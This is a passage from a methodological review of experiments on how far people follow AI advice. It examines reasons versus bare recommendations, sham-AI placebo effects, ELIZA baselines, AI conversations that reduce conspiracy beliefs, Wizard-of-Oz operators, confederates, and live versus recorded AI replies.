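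*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report such a result. In its experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then saw an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio, chosen at random, and could revise their own. Half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Without the explanation, 32% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios appeared in people's final choices, compared with 41% with it.

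That difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.179), and Choi and colleagues report only that they found no statistically reliable evidence of an effect. The interval runs from about 4 percentage points less influence to 22 more, so the explanation might have had no effect or increased the recommendation's influence by two thirds. In a study of 118 students who answered 2,828 questions, Zhang (2023, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*) also found that a written justification had no significant effect on the weight students gave to advice.

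Even if both groups moved by the same amount, the causes could differ. People who receive no reasons may rely on the advisor, while people who receive good reasons may rely on those instead. For example, a bare recommendation might move people 7 points through deference, while a recommendation with reasons might move them 2 points through deference and 5 through the reasons. The second group would then be relying mostly on reasons, which is much of what philosophers want people to do with moral advice.

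An experiment could check for this by independently varying the advisor's reputation and whether it gives reasons. If people rely on reasons instead of trust when they can, a bad reputation should reduce the influence of a bare recommendation more than that of a well-argued one. Landes and colleagues never tested a bare recommendation from the absurd AI. In Study 2 the final advice always came with good reasons, and in Study 3 the AI always had a good record. The trolley experiment did vary the source and the argument independently, and neither made a detectable difference. But it varied the source only through a few words of introduction, which may affect trust less than watching an AI fail.

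### What a bare recommendation can convey

A recommendation without reasons may still be evidence. AdviceAI had given Study 3's participants several sensible answers before it recommended selling the laptop for more, so they had some grounds for trusting its judgment. Their response can still be called deference, because Landes and colleagues use the term for giving considerable weight to what a source says. Whether the deference was a mistake depends partly on those grounds and partly on the philosophical dispute over moral testimony.

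People may also think of reasons for themselves, which would count against calling their response deference. Someone who reads a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money can see the argument for it without help, and the filler even repeats both prices. Landes and colleagues correctly say that the filler contains no relevant new information, but a reminder of the prices can still change someone's mind.

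The group with absurd reasons is some evidence against this explanation. Those participants could also have thought of the extra $100, yet they moved the other way. But talk of sentient laptops may have distracted them or made the case for selling look silly. A clearer test would give one group the restated dilemma with no recommendation. If that group moved towards the selfish option too, the reminder would be responsible. Experimenters could also ask people to write down what they were thinking before they gave their final answers.

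If people do supply their own reasons, an AI's reasons should matter more on subjects they know little about. The health study fits this pattern, since few people can think of an argument for or against an obscure medical claim. *Just the facts*, a study in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, also fits. Its conversations weakened those beliefs in several variations of the experiment, but had no effect when the experimenters told the AI to persuade people without counterevidence.

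Like the drone-strike experiments, Study 3 had no group that answered twice without advice. If people left alone would have drifted 3 points towards altruism, the bare recommendation moved them about 10 points and the absurd reasons only 4. If they would have drifted 3 points the other way, the two figures swap. Drift would not change the differences between the forms of advice, including the difference between good reasons and none.

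The study used only selfish advice because Study 2 had found that selfish and altruistic advice were both persuasive, and that selfish advice had the stronger effect. Reasons may matter more for altruistic advice, because people asked to give up $100 may want to know why, while those already tempted by the extra $100 may need only permission to take it.

### When reasons do add influence

Giving reasons had a large effect in one experiment on moral dilemmas. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people answer 18 dilemmas aloud after hearing answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI. The answers were recordings in a synthetic voice, and 12 of them went against common moral norms. People conformed more when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical justification than when it gave only an answer, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations.

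The groups had only about 40 people each, and the experimenters did not match the length of the messages. The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, it reflects agreement with answers derived from a control group, but the AI's answers were supposed to oppose that group's.

Even if the result is sound, it may be compatible with that of Landes and colleagues. In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers described it as soulless or not fully trained. An AI that keeps recommending what most people consider wrong looks faulty unless it explains itself. Giving reasons may therefore have removed a suspicion that the laptop advice never raised.

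Reasons may add influence because people weigh them or because an explanation makes the AI look more competent. Where questions have right answers, experimenters can separate these possibilities by checking whether reasons help people reject wrong advice as well as accept right advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI's predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and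 37.7% with them.

Explanations were much more useful in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from a law-school admission test. With explanations, people agreed with the AI's correct answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%, and avoided its wrong answers 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. This is probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but can't check whether a particular student's study habits will lead to a pass.

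Moral arguments are often closer to the logic questions in this respect, since readers can check whether the conclusion follows. An experiment could therefore compare sound moral arguments with equally fluent ones that contain a real flaw. Study 3's absurd reasons are too extreme for this, because a person can reject a claim about sentient laptops without thinking about the promise to the uncle.

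## Sham AI systems and off-topic conversations

A bare recommendation is still advice, so experimenters can also use a null advisor, which gives none. The null advisor may be a real AI or one that people only believe is there. Using one lets experimenters measure how much of an AI's apparent influence comes from contact with the AI or from expecting it to help.

The idea comes from the medical placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill may feel better because they expect to, so medical researchers credit a drug only with the improvement beyond what a placebo produces. With three groups, an experimenter can do the same for an AI:

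effect of the AI's help = result with a working AI − result with a sham AI

effect of expecting help = result with a sham AI − result with no AI

In a drug trial, the drug and the sugar pill look alike, so both groups of patients have the same expectations. Advice can't be disguised this way, because it only works if people notice its content. For example, someone who has chatted with an AI about gardening knows that it hasn't advised them on their pension. A random advisor is closer to a sugar pill, since its recommendations resemble a real advisor's, but it isn't inert, because people move towards what it recommends.

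In studies of other software too, participants can often tell a new system from the old one, and the instructions may even say which is which, as Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. Their search of the computing literature found only four studies that had compared a working system with a sham version. Shams are easiest to build when the help would be invisible anyway, for example when an AI supposedly adjusts the difficulty of a task in the background. A sham system does none of the AI's work, unlike a Wizard-of-Oz system, in which a hidden person does it.

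### Expecting help from an AI that isn't there

In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. They told one group that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told another that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and adapt the puzzles to their stress. A third group expected no adaptation. Everyone actually got the same 20 words in random order.

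The analysis covers 255 people and excludes others, mainly because they had misunderstood the instructions. Those with the error-based "AI" expected to perform better than the control group did, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam "AI" had no significant effect on either rating. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, which solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

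The second experiment had 100 recruits, and the analysis included 75 of them. Each attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. The sham made their forecasts more accurate, because they underestimated themselves without it. Afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the "AI", so ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that it improved their performance.

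People who expected more help from the "AI" tended to improve more with it (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect on performance. However, some people did the "AI" puzzles second, and practice could have raised both their expectations and their scores, which would produce the same correlation.

The experiment can't rule out a modest improvement, either. Kosch and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 2.8 percentage points, assuming that the difference between each person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the reported results imply a standard deviation of about 25. A rough 95% interval for the sham's effect runs from 5 points worse to 6 points better.

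People also expect more from an "AI" version of a device they have used for years. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, one with predictive AI that smoothed the cursor's path, and one with AI guided by a sensor under the left hand. The experimenters staged a small connection error to make the predictive AI more believable. On a seven-point scale, students rated their expected performance at 3.61 with the plain mouse, 5.57 with the predictive one and 5.64 with the sensor.

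The students' performance hardly changed. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second. Questionnaires about workload and usability showed no reliable differences either, although in interviews students called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster". With 28 participants, the study could have missed a small effect on any of these measures.

### When the description says the AI is harmful

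*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an unflattering description of an AI would remove the expectations that flattering ones seem to create. The laboratory study had 66 participants, 64 of whom were included in the analysis. A letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI switched on and 200 times with it off. The AI was meant to adapt the pace of the task to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers, but the pace was random throughout.

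The experimenters told about half the participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the rest that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress. The description made no detectable difference to how well people expected to do. Participants' estimates of their score, averaged across those made before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the "AI" on and 130 with it off.

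The 58 participants in the behavioural data were slightly faster with the "AI" on (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%). The gain in accuracy amounts to between one and two extra correct answers in 200, whereas people's estimates differed by about 13. Practice had a larger effect on speed, with the average response time falling from 619 milliseconds in the first half of the experiment to 596 in the second.

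To explain the change, Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the noisy accumulation of evidence. In its simplest form, the evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts on average towards the correct one. The person answers when it reaches either boundary. If v is the drift rate, a is the distance between the boundaries and the noise is set to 1,

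chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × a))

average response time = (a / 2v) × tanh(v × a / 2) + non-decision time

Non-decision time is the time taken to see the letter and press the key, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose v is 2, a is 1.1 and non-decision time is 385 milliseconds. The person is then right 90% of the time and takes 605 milliseconds on average. Raising the drift rate by 5% increases accuracy to 91% and makes responses about 5 milliseconds faster. Moving the boundaries 5% further apart instead also increases accuracy to 91%, but makes responses about 16 milliseconds slower. People who become both faster and more accurate therefore can't simply be choosing to take more care.

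In the fitted model, the drift rate was higher and the boundaries were slightly wider when people thought the AI was on. Non-decision time was also shorter, mainly among those who had read the negative description. Kloft and colleagues conclude that believing the AI was on made people gather information faster, perhaps because they felt more confident. They also argue that participants weren't just trying to please the experimenters, because then those who had read the negative description should have done worse.

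The evidence that performance improved at all is weaker than this account suggests. The paper reports a standardised difference in speed of 0.12. With 58 people, a difference of that size would be far from significant in an ordinary comparison of each person's two averages. The paper's regression gives strong evidence because it uses about 22,500 responses and allows people to differ in overall speed, but not in how they react to the sham. If people do react differently, leaving out that variation makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

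The evidence on expectations is stronger, but some participants may not have taken in the negative description. Kloft and colleagues gave it to another 90 people online and asked only what they expected. One group could continue whether or not they had understood the description, and they expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI. The other group first had to answer questions about the description correctly. They expected only about 3 more right answers, which was not distinguishable from zero, but they still expected to be somewhat faster and to do better overall. One participant had "no doubt that this one will do the same" as other AI models and improve performance.

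These tasks measure skill, and there is less evidence on how a sham AI affects judgments. Kloft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with high expectations of a sham system took greater risks. Von Felten and colleagues cite one by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how far they followed its advice. An advice experiment could test whether a sham AI affects judgments by telling one group that an AI is choosing the order of the questions and asking them to answer each question twice. If this group revised its answers less than people with no AI, perhaps because they were more confident, the usual comparison between AI advice and no AI would understate the effect of the advice.

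### Expectations that change the conversation

A person's expectations can change a chatbot's replies, but not the contents of a sugar pill. Someone who expects kindness may write more warmly, and a language model may reply more warmly as a result. The expectation then affects both the treatment and how the person experiences it.

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had 310 people try a chatbot for mental health support. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the experimenters described the chatbot to each person as a text-completion program without motives, an AI trained to have empathy, or a manipulative AI that would act nice to sell a service. About half of each group then talked to GPT-3, an early large language model,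 and the rest talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns in the user's message and fills in stock replies.

The table gives average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Description of the chatbot | GPT-3 is trustworthy | ELIZA is trustworthy | GPT-3 gave effective advice | ELIZA gave effective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 1.83 | 4.52 | 1.26 |
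| No motives | 4.59 | 1.88 | 3.65 | 1.24 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 | 3.58 | 1.09 |

The descriptions significantly affected both ratings of GPT-3 and neither rating of ELIZA. ELIZA is useful as a comparison because its rules leave it little room to adapt to a user's tone. If the descriptions had affected its ratings as much as GPT-3's, people would probably have been interpreting similar replies differently. The effect appeared only with GPT-3, which suggests that the descriptions may have worked partly by changing the conversation.

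However, ELIZA was a very poor chatbot. Its users strongly agreed that it often said things that didn't make sense, with average ratings above 6, while GPT-3's averages were below 3. Ratings of ELIZA were so close to the bottom of the scale that a bad description could hardly lower them. A good description could still have raised them, but a few minutes of nonsense may have outweighed it. Fluent replies written in advance would make a better comparison, because they would be fixed but not obviously defective.

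Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for the feedback more directly by measuring how positive or negative each message was. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that conversations became more positive over time when people believed the AI was empathetic and more negative when they thought it malicious. The evidence for the negative spiral is stronger. When people judged GPT-3 manipulative, their messages and the chatbot's became more negative on both of the paper's measures. When people judged it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, but the trend was significant on only one measure, and their own messages showed no significant trend. ELIZA's messages showed no significant trend in any group.

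These results group people by the motive they reported after the chat, not by the description they were assigned. MIT News reports that only 44% of people who were warned about a manipulative AI believed the warning, while 88% of those told it was caring believed that description. Some people may have judged the chatbot manipulative because the conversation had already gone badly. Perceived motives were linked to trust even for ELIZA, where the assigned descriptions had no detectable effect on trust. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people who judged ELIZA caring rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, while those who judged it manipulative rated it at 1.35.

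### ELIZA in Turing tests

Researchers have also used ELIZA to check whether participants are paying attention. In a Turing test, judges hold text conversations and try to tell people from machines. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) criticises an earlier large public test for having no baseline. Language models passed as human about 40% of the time in that test, but inattentive judges could have produced the same figure.

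*React to This (RTT)* (2025) reports a test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, the crude program ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. If the judges had been answering carelessly, the three rates would have been much closer together. The two baselines also put GPT-4's rate in context, about 70% of the way from ELIZA's to that of real people.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then choose the human. Random guessing would pick the machine 50% of the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that they chose it 36% of the time without those instructions, and chose ELIZA 23% of the time. Judges usually recognised ELIZA as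 the machine, so a general inability to tell people from programs doesn't explain why they chose GPT-4.5 with a persona so often.

A crude baseline won't necessarily score lowest. In the 2023 test, ELIZA passed as human 22% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 did with its best instructions (20%). Experimenters who use a simple program as a baseline should therefore find out why people respond to it the way they do, rather than assume its score reflects only guessing.

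### Conversations about something else

In persuasion experiments, the usual null advisor is a real AI that talks about another subject. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments that used such an advisor, with a total of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the theory. Others had a conversation with the same structure about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated their belief again afterwards.

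In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4% after the debunking conversation and by 1.0% after the neutral one. In the second, it fell by 19.4% and 2.9%, respectively. On the 100-point scale, the groups differed by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second.

Besides equalising time and contact with an AI, the neutral conversation accounts for changes that would happen anyway. The experimenters kept only people who rated their belief above the midpoint, and some of them will have rated it unusually high that day. Their next rating would tend to be lower even without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean.

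*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a similar experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, shows how misleading follow-up results can be without this correction. Average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after a debunking conversation and was 70.3 about a month later, so 80% of the fall had lasted. But belief in the control group had also declined by then, and the paper's main analysis estimates that only about half of the original effect remained.

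The off-topic conversation leaves other differences between the groups. Only the debunking group learns that the AI disagrees and which answer it favours, reads its evidence, and can guess what the experimenters hope to find. This group also spends several minutes thinking about their belief, while the control group thinks about something else. The 16.8-point effect therefore combines the effects of the evidence, deference to the AI, a wish to please the experimenters, and people's own reconsideration of their belief.

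Rabb and colleagues compared a debunking conversation with two controls. Their 1,224 participants either discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with it about working from home, or read a statement, without counterarguments, that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the off-topic chat, but by only 9.3 points more than the statement. Being told that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory could therefore account for just under 30% of the apparent effect.

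Rabb and colleagues argue that the result can't be due to a wish to please, because the statement made the desired answer just as clear. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may find it harder to resist an AI that has answered their objections for several minutes than a single sentence. The statement also lacked both the conversation and the arguments, so the remaining 9.3 points can't be attributed to the arguments alone. *Just the facts* offers a closer comparison, in which an AI without counterevidence still talked with people and tried to persuade them, but had no effect.

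Deference may still play some part. In both of Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted generative AI more changed their beliefs more. But the estimated effects were still about 7 to 14 points for people with minimal trust in AI, so the effect did not depend on high trust. The people compared already differed in trust and may have differed in other ways too.

An off-topic conversation may also have effects of its own. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people rated technology's empathy at 67.8 after five days of friendly chats with an AI and at 51.6 after five days of journaling. Their trust in AI did not differ detectably. A friendly chat is therefore inadequate as the only control in a study of how an AI changes people's opinions of AI, because the chat itself may produce part of that change.

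For other subjects, it would be useful to add an AI that discusses the belief without taking a side. It could ask people what their evidence is and how sure they are, but offer no verdict or facts of its own. If its questions don't hint at an answer, comparing this with the off-topic chat would show how much people change their minds when an AI only keeps them thinking about the question.

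## Who delivers the advice: hidden operators, confederates, scripts and constrained language models

The baseline advice can come from a hidden person typing the AI's replies, a confederate speaking them, a script written in advance, or a language model instructed to hold a fixed position. These methods differ in what they leave outside the experimenter's control. A script fixes every word but can't answer a question, while a hidden operator can answer anything but may give different replies to two participants who ask the same thing.

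### A person behind the machine

In the early 1980s, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz wanted to know whether people would put up with an imperfect "listening typewriter". Participants spoke into a microphone, and a typist in the next room typed what they said, leaving out any word that wasn't in a fixed dictionary. The text then appeared on the participant's screen.

Kelley applied the method to a calendar program that people could instruct in everyday English. Kelley called it the "OZ paradigm", after the wizard in L. Frank Baum's novel, who is really an ordinary man behind a screen. At first, Kelley simulated all of the program's language processing. Then 15 people used a partly working version while Kelley stepped in where necessary and gradually added to its vocabulary and functions. Six more people tested the resulting program.

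The replies improved from one participant to the next, which was an advantage for Kelley, who was building a product. In an experiment on influence, this would be a flaw because later participants would hear from a better advisor than earlier ones.

*Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993) sets out three requirements for experimenters. First, the system behind the conversation, such as a database, should either work properly or be completely simulated, because an unreliable prototype reveals only its own limitations. Second, the task should be open enough to have several acceptable outcomes. If the instructions are too detailed, participants repeat the experimenter's phrases instead of using their own. Third, operators need ready-made replies and guidelines based on pilot sessions. For a simulated travel agency, the researchers wrote about 40 pages of text that the operator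 could call up from menus, along with a "Wait ..." message to send while looking for an answer. Some of their simulations took 20 to 40 pilot sessions to prepare.

These conditions suit research on how people talk to computers. Experiments on advice need a narrower task, because it is hard to measure how much people change their answers when each participant works on a slightly different problem.

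Dahlbäck and colleagues also had particular trouble simulating systems that give advice, because their operators found it hard to give the same answer to similar questions from different people, or even from the same person. An operator can look up a hotel price but has to make a fresh judgment each time someone asks for advice. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by setting the recommendation in advance or choosing it at random, and leaving only the wording to the operator.

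A hidden operator lets experimenters hold the advisor constant while changing what participants believe about it. Dahlbäck and colleagues collected 60 conversations in which half the participants thought they were using a computer and half knew that a person was replying. Ideally, the operator in such a comparison doesn't know what each participant believes, because knowing may change how the operator behaves. Dahlbäck and colleagues argued for concealing the operator, which involves deceiving participants. They doubted that participants could simply pretend to be talking to a machine, because people adjust their language to a computer in ways they barely control.

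### What operators add without meaning to

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI) published between 2001 and 2011. Of these, 90.7% limited what the operator could say or do, but only 11% limited what the operator could perceive. Even an operator limited to 20 fixed replies may notice that a participant is being sarcastic or looks worried, and pick a reply accordingly. The machine then seems to understand the participant as a person would, so the participant may trust it more than any real machine of that kind would deserve.

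Riek found that few of the experiments reported measuring operators' errors (3.7%) or training operators beforehand (5.4%), so readers can't tell whether the operators were careful or well trained. Under Riek's guidelines, researchers should therefore report how many operators took part, who they were, how much training they had, whether they knew the hypothesis, and how the experimenters controlled what operators perceived, produced and got wrong.

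An operator who knows the hypothesis may bias the results toward it. For example, an operator who expects people to defer to a confident advisor might write slightly firmer messages in the "confident" condition, or concede less readily when a participant objects. Concealing the hypothesis from operators helps, but they usually have to know which condition they are delivering.

Operators who know the condition may still fail to deliver it. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), eight student workers posed as automated customer-service agents in 2,148 written conversations with 179 people. The software assigned a negative, neutral or positive target for how each customer should feel at the end, and the workers wrote the replies themselves. They succeeded most clearly with negative targets. Customers in the positive and neutral conditions ended in much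 the same mood as each other. If an experiment on advice found no difference in influence between a "warm" operator and a "neutral" one, this might be because participants had received nearly the same treatment.

The pace of replies also varies. In *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2013) compared three studies and found that when operators sent several text messages in a row, the time they allowed for reading each one varied significantly within and between studies. A comparable set-up with spoken output avoided this variation. Operators are also slower than language models. At 40 words a minute, a person needs two and a half minutes to type a 100-word reply that a model can produce in a few seconds.

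Delays are worst for an experiment when they differ between conditions. If operators take longer to defend a wrong recommendation than a right one, participants may read the pause as doubt, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that they spotted a weak argument. Holding each reply until a set time has passed removes the difference, as long as that time is longer than operators normally need. Adding the same wait to every reply leaves the difference in place.

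*Wizard of Oz (WOZ)*, a chapter in a 1997 handbook from the EAGLES project, recommends that operators be consistent in content, style and pace, and names fatigue and differences in aptitude as the main causes of inconsistency. Using one operator removes the differences between operators, but that person will tire in a large study. With several operators, each should work in every condition, in random order. If one operator plays only the humanlike advisor and another only the machinelike one, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the advisor from the effect of the operator. The chapter also describes having one person work out the answer while another handles the conversation. This is meant to make replies more consistent without making them slower, but the chapter notes that experiments have yet to verify this.

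When Kelley and Gould began, the main worry was that a hidden person would be better than any machine, but operators are now often worse than language models. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) mention slow replies and gaps in expertise as drawbacks of having people simulate generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*. A student who poses as a chatbot will probably know less about pensions, tax or medicine than the chatbot would. An experiment with such an operator could therefore underestimate how far people follow a current system, while an experiment from the 1980s could overestimate how far people would have followed the machines of that time.

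Researchers still use hidden operators even when a working system is available. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that run on language models and describes the technique as still "prevalent" for simulating advanced dialogue and for getting around the models' unreliability. It cites six studies, about 7% of the total, as examples rather than a full count. The review also excluded studies in which a language model wasn't a core part of the robot, so it would miss experiments in which a person did all the talking. An earlier survey by Seaborn and colleagues gives a better idea of frequency for voice-based systems, with 27% of studies over two decades relying on a hidden operator.

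### Confederates and the pressure of other people

A hidden operator pretends to be a machine, whereas a confederate pretends to be another participant. The best-known confederates took part in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, from which Deutsch and Gerard adapted their line-matching task. A student joined a group whose other members all worked for Asch, and everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, 36.8% of the 123 students' answers were wrong in the majority's direction, compared with under 1% among students who judged alone. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority's wrong answers. When one confederate answered correctly, the error rate fell by about three quarters.

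Asch controlled what the confederates said, the order in which they spoke and whether they agreed, but he could not fully control their tone of voice, expressions or reactions when the student hesitated. Deutsch and Gerard's partitions and lights removed these cues, but also much of the social pressure. Confederates are therefore the better choice when that pressure is part of what an experiment measures. In research on AI, a confederate could pose as another user who openly follows or rejects the AI's advice, which would show how much of the AI's influence depends on whether other people follow it.

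Robots can replace human confederates and repeat the same answer in the same tone at every session. In 2018, Vollmer, Read and colleagues had people do Asch's task alongside three small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right alone but 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults went along with human confederates but not with the robots, so using robots to make confederates more consistent can remove the effect in adults.

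The task probably matters too. The adults could see the lines for themselves, while the people who conformed to an AI in the study by Venerina and colleagues were judging moral dilemmas with no answer they could check. Experiments on whether people conform to AI systems need to vary how hard the question is as well as who gives the answer.

Confederates are harder to control when they have to hold a conversation. Kuhlen and Brennan (2012), in *Language in dialogue*, ask when a confederate can act as a conversational partner without changing the nature of the dialogue. A large part of the problem is what the confederate knows. Suppose participants describe a picture to a confederate who has already heard 30 people describe it. The confederate may nod too early, or fail to ask about details that would puzzle a real listener. Speakers adapt to signs that a listener has understood, so participants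 will probably give shorter and vaguer descriptions than they would to someone who needed the information.

A confederate who knows that the recommendation is wrong may also reveal this to participants by hesitating, looking away or sounding apologetic. The experimenter can guard against this by giving the confederate a card that shows the recommendation but not whether it is correct.

Experimenters can also avoid acting by giving real participants a motive to persuade. The human advisors in the financial experiment by Greubel and colleagues worked for a commission, as a salesperson does, so nobody had to rehearse them. But they made their own arguments in their own words, so the experimenters controlled which side they argued, but the quality of their arguments varied.

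### Scripts and the loss of a reply

The simplest way to give every participant the same advice is to write it beforehand. Krügel and colleagues could therefore delete the argument from a recommendation and keep the rest word for word. Prewritten advice also doesn't require an operator, who might get tired and would have to be kept unaware of the hypothesis.

Scripts also let experimenters separate features that occur together in a real system. An AI that stays silent when it is unsure will usually give better advice when it speaks, so people who follow that advice more often may be responding to its quality. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) kept the quality of the advice constant and had an AI withhold it at random in a series of financial decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted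 more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent, while people who didn't tended to accept less.

A script, however, can't respond to what a participant says unless it branches, and a branching script soon becomes unmanageable. If participants can make ten kinds of remark at each of three turns, and the reply depends on everything they have said so far, the experimenter needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. Most scripts therefore cover either a single message or a conversation in which the participant says little, like the one with the robot in the drone-strike experiments.

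A script loses very little when the advice is a bare recommendation, which is the same whatever the participant was thinking. But in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI addressed each person's own evidence for a conspiracy theory. A prepared text would have missed many people's reasons and would probably have persuaded fewer people, both because it didn't answer their evidence and because an advisor that ignores a question looks incompetent. If a live AI persuades more people than a script does, the difference can't be attributed to either cause alone.

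Experimenters can study responsiveness more directly by reusing conversations. Suppose that one participant talks to a live AI, and another with the same belief reads the AI's side of that conversation. Both get the same arguments in the same words, but only the first gets arguments that respond to what they said. Averaged over many such pairs, the difference in how far people move is the effect of taking part in a conversation tailored to them. (Separating the taking part from the tailoring would need a third participant, who chats with an AI that sends the same arguments regardless of the replies.)

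The choice of wording can also skew the result. An experimenter who shows everyone the clearest of 20 AI replies has tested only that reply, and the typical reply may be less persuasive. Preparing several versions and assigning them at random makes the result depend less on any one wording.

### The same advice live and recorded

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used live AI replies in one study and recorded ones in the next. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could leave any answer blank or say they didn't know. Some could also put each question to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong.

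In Study 1a, the software sent the question to the model and displayed its reply. About 10% of requests failed. In Study 1b, participants who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers to that question, drawn at random from replies the model had given earlier. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI available | Difference |
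|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live replies | 314 | 36% | 6% | 30 points |
| Study 1b, recorded replies | 310 | 44% | 3% | 41 points |

The effect was large in both studies, so the recorded replies clearly worked. It was 11 points larger with recorded replies than with live ones, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 21 points, calculated from the reported statistics. But 8 of the 11 points come from a difference between the groups without AI, which the method of delivering the AI's replies can't have affected. The two studies recruited separate samples, which evidently differed in how readily they admitted ignorance.

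The failed requests could account for the other 3 points. Suppose that people asked the AI about every question, and that those who got no reply declined to answer 36% of the time, like the group without AI. The overall figure of 6% then breaks down as

0.06 = 0.10 × 0.36 + 0.90 × rate among people who got a reply

which gives a rate of about 3%, the same as with recordings. So the results offer no good evidence that live and recorded advice differ here. A proper test would assign people at random to live replies, recorded replies or no AI within one study.

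Even a perfect match on this task wouldn't mean that recordings can replace live AI in general. Participants asked a fixed question and got a brief answer with no discussion, so using a recording removed hardly any responsiveness.

Marcoccia and colleagues used recordings in their three later studies, which helped them isolate the effect of paying people for accuracy. In Study 2, participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among people with access to the AI, payment raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. The advice came from the same set of recordings whether or not people were paid, so the improvement can't have come from better advice. Paid participants asked for advice less often, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. But Study 4 displayed the advice automatically, so participants couldn't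 avoid it by not asking, and payment still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

Access to the AI cost people money in Study 2's paid groups. Those with the AI answered 17% of questions correctly, declined to answer 2%, and lost an average of about 6 cents a question. Those without it answered 33% correctly, declined 21%, and lost about 1 cent a question.

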